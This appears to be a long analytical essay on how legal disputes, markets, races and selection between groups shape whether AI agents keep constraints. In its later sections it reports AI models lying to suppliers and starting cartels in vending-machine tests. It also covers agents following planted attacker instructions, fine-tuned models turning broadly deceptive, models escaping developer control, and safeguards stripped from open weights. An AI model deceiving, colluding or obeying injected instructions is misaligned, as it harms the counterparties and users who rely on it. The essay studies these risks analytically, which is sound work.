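The appeals court saw no link between the department's action and the company's advocacy. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad motives, but held that good intentions make no difference under the law, which covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

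The judges also assessed the technical risk differently. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it, and that the department and cloud providers test every new model before use. The appeals court majority replied that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Both points can be true, since the running copies pose little risk of sudden change, but a customer that depends on a line of models has to trust what the developer will train into the next one.

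Outside supporters of the department make a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do. It is a weaker reason for forbidding defence contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

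Anthropic would probably have lost the contract just for refusing the term, but the public quarrel made the punishment much broader. The lost contract and the broader punishment would both discourage other developers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

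On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The designation stands for now, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

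### Who gained and lost business

The Defense Department quickly reduced its use of Claude. In September, its chief technology officer said that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI platform on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The original negotiations had concerned this platform.

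The replacements may also be constrained. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he runs a competing company. If a technical safeguard can prevent some of the same uses without giving the supplier a contractual veto, the department may have rejected contractual constraints while accepting technical ones.

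The measures also affected customers outside the military. Before Judge Lin suspended the measures in March, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most its defence agreement could have paid per year on average. The company therefore had much more to lose from the government's power over other firms' dealings with it than from losing the government's own business.

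Anthropic still prospered. It generated billions of dollars in cash during a half-year that included the worst months of the dispute, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart just after the ban. Some people may have downloaded it in support, while others had just heard of it for the first time. The injunction protected the company from much of the damage, so its growth doesn't show that a developer could survive the full penalties.

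Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also lists "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety as a risk. A smaller developer that depended more on government contracts would have had a stronger reason to give in.

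### A limit that every state would share

Governments would have less reason to punish limits on autonomous weapons if their rivals accepted the same limits. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to deploy such weapons. If only one does, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both do, neither has an advantage and each loses 1, because accidents and rapid escalation become more likely. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by deploying regardless of what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did.

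On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reported that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

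So far the states have agreed only to negotiate, and no country has given up a weapon as a result. Two major military powers have resisted, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict if they doubt that others would comply. They have some reason to doubt it, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for human approval into one that doesn't, and inspecting the drone might not reveal the change. But 13 years of talks would be hard to explain if each country would always do better by deploying. Some governments evidently think that a shared limit could benefit them, or at least that they would lose support by refusing to discuss one.

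### Agents loyal to one nation

Competition between countries may favour constraints that protect only an agent's own country. Hendrycks warns that group selection promotes kindness within groups and viciousness between them. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop and mercilessly attack other troops. His main concern is that AI agents will treat one another as their group and humans as outsiders. He expects an AI group to exclude humans unless humans make the group more effective.

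The argument also extends to nations, although Hendrycks does not develop it that way. A purchasing agent might be honest with domestic suppliers and lie to foreign ones. Its country would gain from the lower prices and keep the benefits of trust among its own firms. Domestic regulators who tested the agent only on domestic suppliers would conclude that it was constrained. The between-group selection term in the Price equation would be positive for this habit, because it measures whether a trait helps a group expand, regardless of how the trait affects everyone else.

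Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled how such a combination could evolve in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their simulations of early human groups, people differ in two ways. Altruists help their group at their own expense, and parochial people are hostile to outsiders. That gives four types:

| | Altruistic | Not altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Parochial** | Helps the group and fights for it | Shuns outsiders but leaves the fighting to others |
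| **Tolerant** | Helps the group and trades with outsiders | Trades with outsiders and keeps the gains |

Altruism and parochialism, meaning hostility to outsiders, are each a disadvantage inside the group, because altruists give up resources or risk their lives and parochial people miss the gains from trade. Choi and Bowles found that neither trait could have spread by itself under the conditions they thought likely for early humans, but the two could spread together. Parochialism made wars more frequent, and groups with more parochial altruists tended to win them and take over the losers' territory. Hostility to outsiders therefore produced the selection between groups that sustained altruism.

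Most of the time, the simulated populations either consisted mostly of tolerant, selfish people and had few wars, or had many parochial altruists and frequent wars. Each condition tended to maintain itself, because tolerant groups had more partners to trade with and hostile groups had more enemies to fight. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that the incentives of AI developers and governments can produce either races or cooperation on safety. Small changes in those incentives may have large and lasting effects.

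The model is an imperfect guide to AI. Selection in the simulations happened mainly through conquest, whereas modern countries rarely conquer and replace one another. But a government can favour loyal agents without a war by ordering them, as the Defense Department's purchasing shows, and other governments can copy the order within months. Developers can also build loyalty to the nation and hostility to foreigners as separate traits, so an agent could obey its government faithfully and still refuse to deceive anyone.

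### What trade and alliances reward

The reply to Hendrycks is that countries also gain from outsiders' trust. Even in Choi and Bowles's model, parochial people lose trade because of their hostility, so the result depends on how much trade is worth compared with victory in war.

Suppose foreigners' trust increases the work that a country's agents do by 5% in a peaceful year, while in a year of conflict the winner gains 40% and the loser loses 40%. Agents that are hostile to foreigners forgo the 5% but raise the country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, an average gain of 8% in a year of conflict. The hostile agents then do better only if conflict occurs in more than 38% of years. If trust adds 10% instead, the threshold rises to 56%. The threshold would be lower if a single defeat could eliminate a country, or if its hostile agents made conflict more frequent.

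Historical evidence partly supports the reply. In *Networks of military alliances, wars, and international trade* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei found that wars between states have been much rarer since 1950, while trade and alliances have become denser and more stable. Countries that traded heavily with their allies were less likely to fight anyone. Their model suggests this is because trade gives countries an incentive to defend their allies and not to attack them. But nuclear weapons spread in the same period, so trade may explain only part of the decline in wars.

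Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many other trading partners loses less by quarrelling with one of them. By the same reasoning, a country whose AI agents have customers everywhere could let them mistreat a few without losing much.

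Foreign customers for AI must also trust the supplier's government. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight in June 2026 when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. Even an honest agent is a risky purchase if a foreign government can switch it off. To avoid that risk, customers may prefer a domestic supplier even if its agents are less constrained, and Mistral is already building models for defence. Such interference by a government reduces what its own exporters can gain by being trustworthy abroad.

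Trade also protects only those who have something to offer. Hendrycks observes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return. He argues that very capable AI agents would likewise have little reason to cooperate with humans. The same reasoning applies, to a lesser degree, to a small country with no technology or market that larger ones need. Its people would depend on foreign agents being honest with everyone, but their business would give developers hardly any reason to make the agents honest.

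## When catastrophe selects for caution and when it does not

A firm or country that constrains its agents might gain by surviving while its careless rivals destroy themselves, even without help from customers, courts or trading partners. Whether selection works this way depends on who bears the loss. A group here means all the agents that one firm or country runs. A local catastrophe falls mainly on the group that caused it, while a shared catastrophe falls on all groups.

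An accident in biological research can harm only the country where it happens, or it can spread to others. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example of each. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people in the city. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the loss stayed in the country that ran the laboratory. The influenza virus behind the 1977–78 epidemic also seems to have come from a laboratory, but it spread around the world.

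### Losses that stay with the group

Suppose an unconstrained group grows by a factor of 1 + g each period, but a disaster destroys it with probability p. A constrained group stays the same size and has no disasters. The unconstrained group's expected size changes by a factor of (1 − p) × (1 + g) each period, so caution has the higher expected growth only if

p > g / (1 + g)

If g is 10%, p must exceed 9.1%.

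At p = 10%, constrained groups therefore do better on average, but only slightly. If 100 groups of each kind start at the same size, about 12 of the unconstrained ones survive 20 periods, and each grows to 6.7 times its original size. Together they are smaller than the 100 constrained groups, whose share of all agents has risen from 50% to 55%. But the 12 largest groups are all unconstrained, so a manager looking for a successful firm to copy would probably choose one of them.

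The average outcome is misleading when there are few groups. At p = 5%, an unconstrained group's expected size grows by 4.5% per period and reaches 82 times the original after 100 periods, but any given group has only a 0.6% chance of lasting that long. The average is high because the rare survivors have grown almost 14,000-fold. Out of 1,000 unconstrained groups, about six would survive and dominate the population. If there were only three, there is a 98% chance that none would survive, leaving only the constrained groups. Only a handful of firms develop the most capable AI models, so their situation is closer to the case with three groups.

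This arithmetic assumes that the disaster stops the group's agents from running. Bankruptcy may not stop them, as the planned sale of Character.AI's chatbots illustrates. The arithmetic also leaves out selection inside the constrained group. At g = p = 10%, caution's advantage is only 1% per period, so it would disappear if 1% of the constrained agents lost their constraint each period.

### Losses that fall on everyone

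Now suppose that a disaster halves every group. If there would have been 100 constrained and 110 unconstrained agents, there are 50 and 55 instead, and the constrained share is 47.6% either way. In the Price equation, the disaster multiplies mean fitness and the covariance by the same factor, which cancels out. Having tried to prevent the disaster therefore doesn't increase the constrained group's share. Succeeding wouldn't increase it either, because a group that makes a shared disaster less likely protects its rivals as much as itself.

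If the disaster destroys all groups, mean fitness is zero and there is no next round in which constrained agents could have a larger share. Such a disaster also leaves no observers, so anyone looking back will see a history without one, however likely it was. The absence of such disasters in the past is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The chance of a shared disaster also rises with the number of groups taking the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival, and calls it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do so. If three countries each take an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 27%.

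### Whether developers would suffer first

Many disasters would fall between these extremes. Suppose that in each period there is a probability p that the unconstrained group causes a disaster, which destroys a fraction a of its own agents and a fraction b of everyone else's. The ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents then falls on average only if

p × (a − b) / (1 − b) > g / (1 + g)

With g at 10%, this gives:

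| Loss to the group responsible (a) | Loss to other groups (b) | Probability of disaster needed to favour caution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 80% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 50% | Never |

A disaster selects for caution only to the extent that the group that caused it loses a larger fraction of its agents than the constrained group does. In the second row, the constrained group loses four-fifths of its agents and still gains share, so selection can favour caution even when a disaster is terrible for everyone.

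This arithmetic matters for the hopeful view that the worst risks of advanced AI may fall on its developers first. A model that escaped control would start on its developer's computers, with access to the developer's code and perhaps a large role in its research. A company or government could lose its own systems before anyone else was harmed, and would then bear part of the loss itself.

But the group harmed first is not necessarily harmed more. If the harm reaches every other group a year later, a and b end up equal, and the loss affects selection as a shared one would. The delay helps only if the others use it to protect themselves. A very capable model might also avoid doing visible damage until it could act well beyond its developer. And if a customer used a model to design a pathogen, the developer would be no more exposed than anyone else. The view is most plausible for limited failures,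 such as agents that wreck their own firm's data, and least plausible for the most serious disasters.

### Acting before the disaster

Selection works only on what has already happened, whereas people can act to prevent a disaster that has never occurred. *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), tested whether they would. In the game, which Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, six players each started with €40 and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round and saw what the others had given. If the group fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

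A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. The alternative was to give nothing and hope:

| Probability of losing everything | Left if everyone gives a fair share | Expected amount left if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The six players were like six firms or countries facing a shared disaster, and they gave more when the risk was high enough. Still, half of the groups failed even when cooperation would have left them with five times as much. Groups often narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls the worst possible result, because the players had given most of what was needed and still faced the risk.

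Selection would probably have done worse than foresight. Before the disaster, the players who have given least always have the most money, so anyone who copies the richest player gives less. Selfish instructions spread this way among the simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew the threshold for disaster were almost certain to avoid it, even when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that a little less effort would be enough. AI developers face this uncertainty about the threshold, since nobody knows at what level of capability control would fail. Communication may help a little. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against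 collective risks*, groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, though committed free riders ignored the messages.

### Racing to the precipice

Competitors who understand a risk perfectly may still take it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

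A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. With n teams, the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so cutting safety is less likely to turn its own win into a disaster.

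Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as cutting corners:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so its safety is zero in a tie.

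There are exceptions. If skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Later models changed several of these assumptions:

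- **Luck:** Emery-Xu and colleagues let the team with the lower score sometimes win. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger when they discover they are close.
- **Hostility:** In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.
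- **Resources:** Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, have firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms mean more risk, and beyond a critical number they keep racing even though they expect to lose by succeeding.
- **Who bears the loss:** In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe developer may suffer a personal setback that wipes out its own gains. The disaster has become local, so its size deters the developer directly.

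### When a shared disaster deters

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster makes no difference to a race once it is under way. Suppose two countries can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of $10 billion. There is an 80% chance that the AI is safe, in which case the first country to deploy wins the whole prize. Otherwise, both countries lose $100 billion. The expected loss from disaster is $20 billion for both the country that deploys and the one that waits, so it does not affect which position a country prefers. Each prefers to go first once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, although deploying has a negative expected value until the prize exceeds $37.5 billion.

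Doubling the size of the disaster raises the second figure to $62.5 billion and leaves the first unchanged. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". The disaster drops out of the first figure for the same reason that a shared disaster drops out of relative fitness, so in this race foresight is no better than selection at producing caution.

The argument assumes that if one country waits, the other will go ahead at the same level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can each speed up or pause at any time and see what the other does, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If one firm pauses, the other may pause too, because it knows that breaking away would restart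 the race.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of a shared disaster, pacing leaves both firms better off once that risk exceeds about 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and that racing cannot last when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last. The risk of a shared disaster can therefore deter selfish firms from racing, but only if each firm's restraint affects what the other does.

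The value of information about rivals also depends on whether competitors can respond to one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, but they need to see each other's progress to do so. If a firm can hide its most advanced systems for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who adjust their plans as they watch one another, although they also keep their best systems private.

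### Turning shared losses into private ones

In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys does not cancel out. If the country that deployed in the example lost $100 billion and the other lost $80 billion, instead of both losing the same amount, the prize would have to exceed $17.5 billion before either wanted to go first. So if developers suffered more than others, foresight would give them some reason for caution, but only in proportion to the difference.

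A liability payment can create that difference artificially. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice each country's loss, here $200 billion, would stop deployment until the prize was worth the risk to both countries together. Nobody could collect it after a disaster that killed everyone, so the developer would have to put up the money in advance through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not disaster followed.

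Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. But the calculation assumes that the money is forfeited only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If every uncertified deployment forfeited the money, as Tan proposes, $40 billion would have the same effect in this example. That is still far too little for a disaster that could end humanity, but the smaller sum makes the idea more practical for disasters that people would survive.

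Insurance similarly turns a rare future loss into a regular expense, which slows a careless group's growth before any disaster happens. In the example of local losses, a premium that took more than 9.1% of an unconstrained group's resources each period would make it shrink, and no lucky survivors would be left for others to copy. But insurers normally pay the few who suffer a loss out of the premiums of the many who do not. A disaster that hits every customer at once could bankrupt the insurer, and insurers have no record from which to set a price for one that has never happened.

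Near misses could provide some of that missing evidence. They don't directly affect selection, because they destroy nobody. Tan doubts that they would stop a race, since they only make people expect a larger shared loss, which cancels out when a country compares racing with holding back. They could even speed the race up. Suppose a country thinks that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Going first then also seems safer for the world, so the prize needed to justify it falls from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion. If a near miss doubles the expected damage, the prize needed falls to zero.

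A near miss can still encourage caution if it leads to greater penalties for carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could shut them all down. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer later began using its ratings as a factor when setting premiums. Joseph Rees tells this history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). But reactors are easier to inspect than AI models, and no operator expected to dominate the world by finishing a reactor first. Secrecy can also prevent an accident from encouraging caution. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued.

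Making losses private would probably not be enough, because the prize for winning would remain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each count only a third of the danger their own research adds. In the main scenario, racing has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance falls to 33% if each lab counts all the danger from its own research, and to 6% if all three follow the pace that is best for them jointly. If the danger is still shared but speed gives no advantage in winning the prize, the chance is 12%. The inputs, including the 75%, are assumptions, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

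People may also respond less to private risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately. It also raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

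Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. Participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had found no effect, so they need confirmation. If they hold up, a developer that is losing the race may take risks that liability or insurance was supposed to deter.

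## Whether groups stay different for long enough

A scandal, a fine or a disaster can favour groups with many constrained agents only if other groups have fewer. The groups must also stay different long enough for the careful ones to expand, and careless firms or countries must fail or copy the careful ones before competition within groups removes the constraint. Mixing, meaning any movement or copying that makes groups more alike, can interfere with each of these conditions.

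### How much mixing cancels the advantage

In the example of the two markets, 80% of market A's agents and 20% of market B's were constrained at the start. The between-group variance was 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, or 36%. A market's average growth rose by 0.73 per unit of constrained share, while being constrained reduced the number of copies an agent left by 0.1. The two levels of selection therefore balance when

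0.73 × between-group variance = 0.1 × (0.25 − between-group variance)

This gives a between-group variance of 0.03, or 12% of the total.

Suppose that, before the round, each market replaces a fraction m of its agents with random agents from a common pool, half of which are constrained. Each market's distance from the 50% average shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3 × (1 − m). The variance is the square of that distance, so it becomes 0.09 × (1 − m)², which reaches 0.03 when m is about 42%.

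| Agents replaced from the pool | Constrained share in A and B | Between-group share of variance | Change in overall constrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80%, 20% | 36% | +4.2 points |
| 10% | 77%, 23% | 29% | +3.0 points |
| 20% | 74%, 26% | 23% | +1.9 points |
| 42% | 67%, 33% | 12% | 0 |
| 60% | 62%, 38% | 6% | −1.1 points |

Replacing far fewer than 42% of all agents is enough if mixing happens in every round. At 10% per round, the overall constrained share peaks at 56% after four rounds, instead of 67% after seven, and falls below half by round ten.

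The calculation assumes that a market's growth depends linearly on the share of its agents that are constrained. If customers instead trusted a market only when at least three-quarters of its agents were constrained, mixing of 17% would push market A below that threshold and end its advantage.

The effect of mixing also depends on which agents are in the pool. At m = 42%, a pool of only constrained agents would raise their overall share from 50% to 71%, and a pool of only unconstrained agents would lower it to 29%. The variance between markets shrinks by the same amount in both cases. Mixing therefore always weakens selection between groups, but it can also spread constraints, or their absence, much faster than a round of selection does. In the Price equation, this spread counts as a change in transmission.

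### Whether developers and countries differ now

The vending-machine tests give a rough measure of how much developers differ. Four of Anthropic's five Claude Opus models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers, as did one of the four OpenAI models. Counting each model once, the difference between the two companies accounts for about 30% of the variance in whether a model lied. But with only nine models, chance alone would produce a split at least this unfavourable to Anthropic one time in six.

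The differences also don't last. Opus 4.8 stopped lying, but Opus 5 started again. OpenAI's GPT-6 family contains one model that lied and one that Andon Labs never caught lying. A buyer who picked a developer because its last model was honest could easily have ended up with a model that lied.

The gap between countries may be wider. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running leading American models. The test covered only one Chinese developer and one kind of failure, and all of the models are now old.

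### The same models in many firms

Firms that buy their agents have fewer ways to differ than the developers do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the expense of training over millions of instances. This gives it a reason to sell one model to as many firms as possible. If two retailers run the same customer-service agent, a customer who leaves the first because of a false promise may hear the same promise from the second. The retailers can still give the agent different instructions and permissions, but they share whatever habits it acquired in training. Selection on those habits therefore has to act mainly between developers, when retailers change supplier.

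Open-weight models carry such habits across borders. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. The committees attributed the models' popularity to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the best models'. Their three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts.

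Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for using its models. When American firms adopt Qwen, more copies of it run, but Alibaba may earn nothing from them, so a model can spread widely without its developer growing. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* notes that cultural traits can likewise spread between people much like a virus, whether or not they benefit the people who pass them on.

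People disagree about how dangerous this is. The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents their findings as evidence that China wants American companies "addicted" to its models. But Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the three companies had broken any law, and three cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how common the practice is. None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), so their side is missing. A firm that runs Qwen on American servers need not send its customers' conversations to Alibaba, so the stronger worry is about how the model behaves.

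### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation moves capabilities in the other direction, from American developers to Chinese ones. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They accept that it is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale and to the use of proxies to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

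Others dispute how important distillation is. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers had called it one factor among several in the developers' progress.

Some of the agencies' details also conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of that year. DeepSeek can't have used them for the original R1, though it might have used them for later versions. Neither side denies that distillation happens, but they disagree about how much mixing it causes.

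The agencies say that Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 partly to improve customer-service dialogue. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, so some American guests may be talking to a Chinese model that learned some of its conversational style from American models, although it is unclear whether Airbnb's version was trained this way.

### Staff who change firms

People carry practices between developers too, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. This need not make firms alike. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that human groups can stay different despite heavy migration, because newcomers tend to adopt the majority's customs and members punish those who don't. A careful developer could likewise stay careful while hiring from careless ones.

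Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, is more sceptical and finds the evidence for widespread conformity rather weak. In economic experiments, people often copied whoever had earned the most, and cooperation fell because the highest earners were the most selfish. If new employees behave like this, a developer can't count on them wanting to fit in and has to enforce its standards.

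Staff changing jobs can also increase the variance between developers, if engineers who care about restraint leave careless firms for careful ones. People moving between groups usually makes the groups more alike, but it has the opposite effect when they choose an employer for its principles.

### Whether constraints travel with capabilities

Anyone who copies a model's weights also copies its constraints, but the constraints do little to stop someone who wants to remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, which keep the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. The committee also says that, for a few thousand dollars in computing, users can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu (which the agencies call Z.AI).

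A developer can also remove a constraint by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave harmful or deceptive answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers. A firm that fine-tunes a model for one job would therefore need to test how it behaves in others.

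Distillation seems to transmit capabilities more reliably than constraints. DeepSeek trained several existing open models on R1's outputs to improve their reasoning. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. The gap in following planted instructions suggests the same. If DeepSeek had been learning from American models since 2024, as the agencies claim, it did not acquire their resistance to attackers. It may never have tried to, since the agencies say it sought skills such as legal work, writing and answering questions.

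Bad habits may fail to pass from one model to another for the same reason. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which had started every cartel in June's vending-machine contest. In July's contest, Kimi K3 broke only one agreement. This is weak evidence, because the rivals were different and Kimi K3 may have made few agreements to break. But the skills Moonshot reportedly wanted included software engineering and mathematics, and examples of those would rarely involve price-fixing.

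Some traits do pass through data with no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, then trained another model on the lists. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or closely matched parameters, so it is a much greater concern for a developer that trains new versions on the outputs of old ones than for Alibaba learning from Claude.

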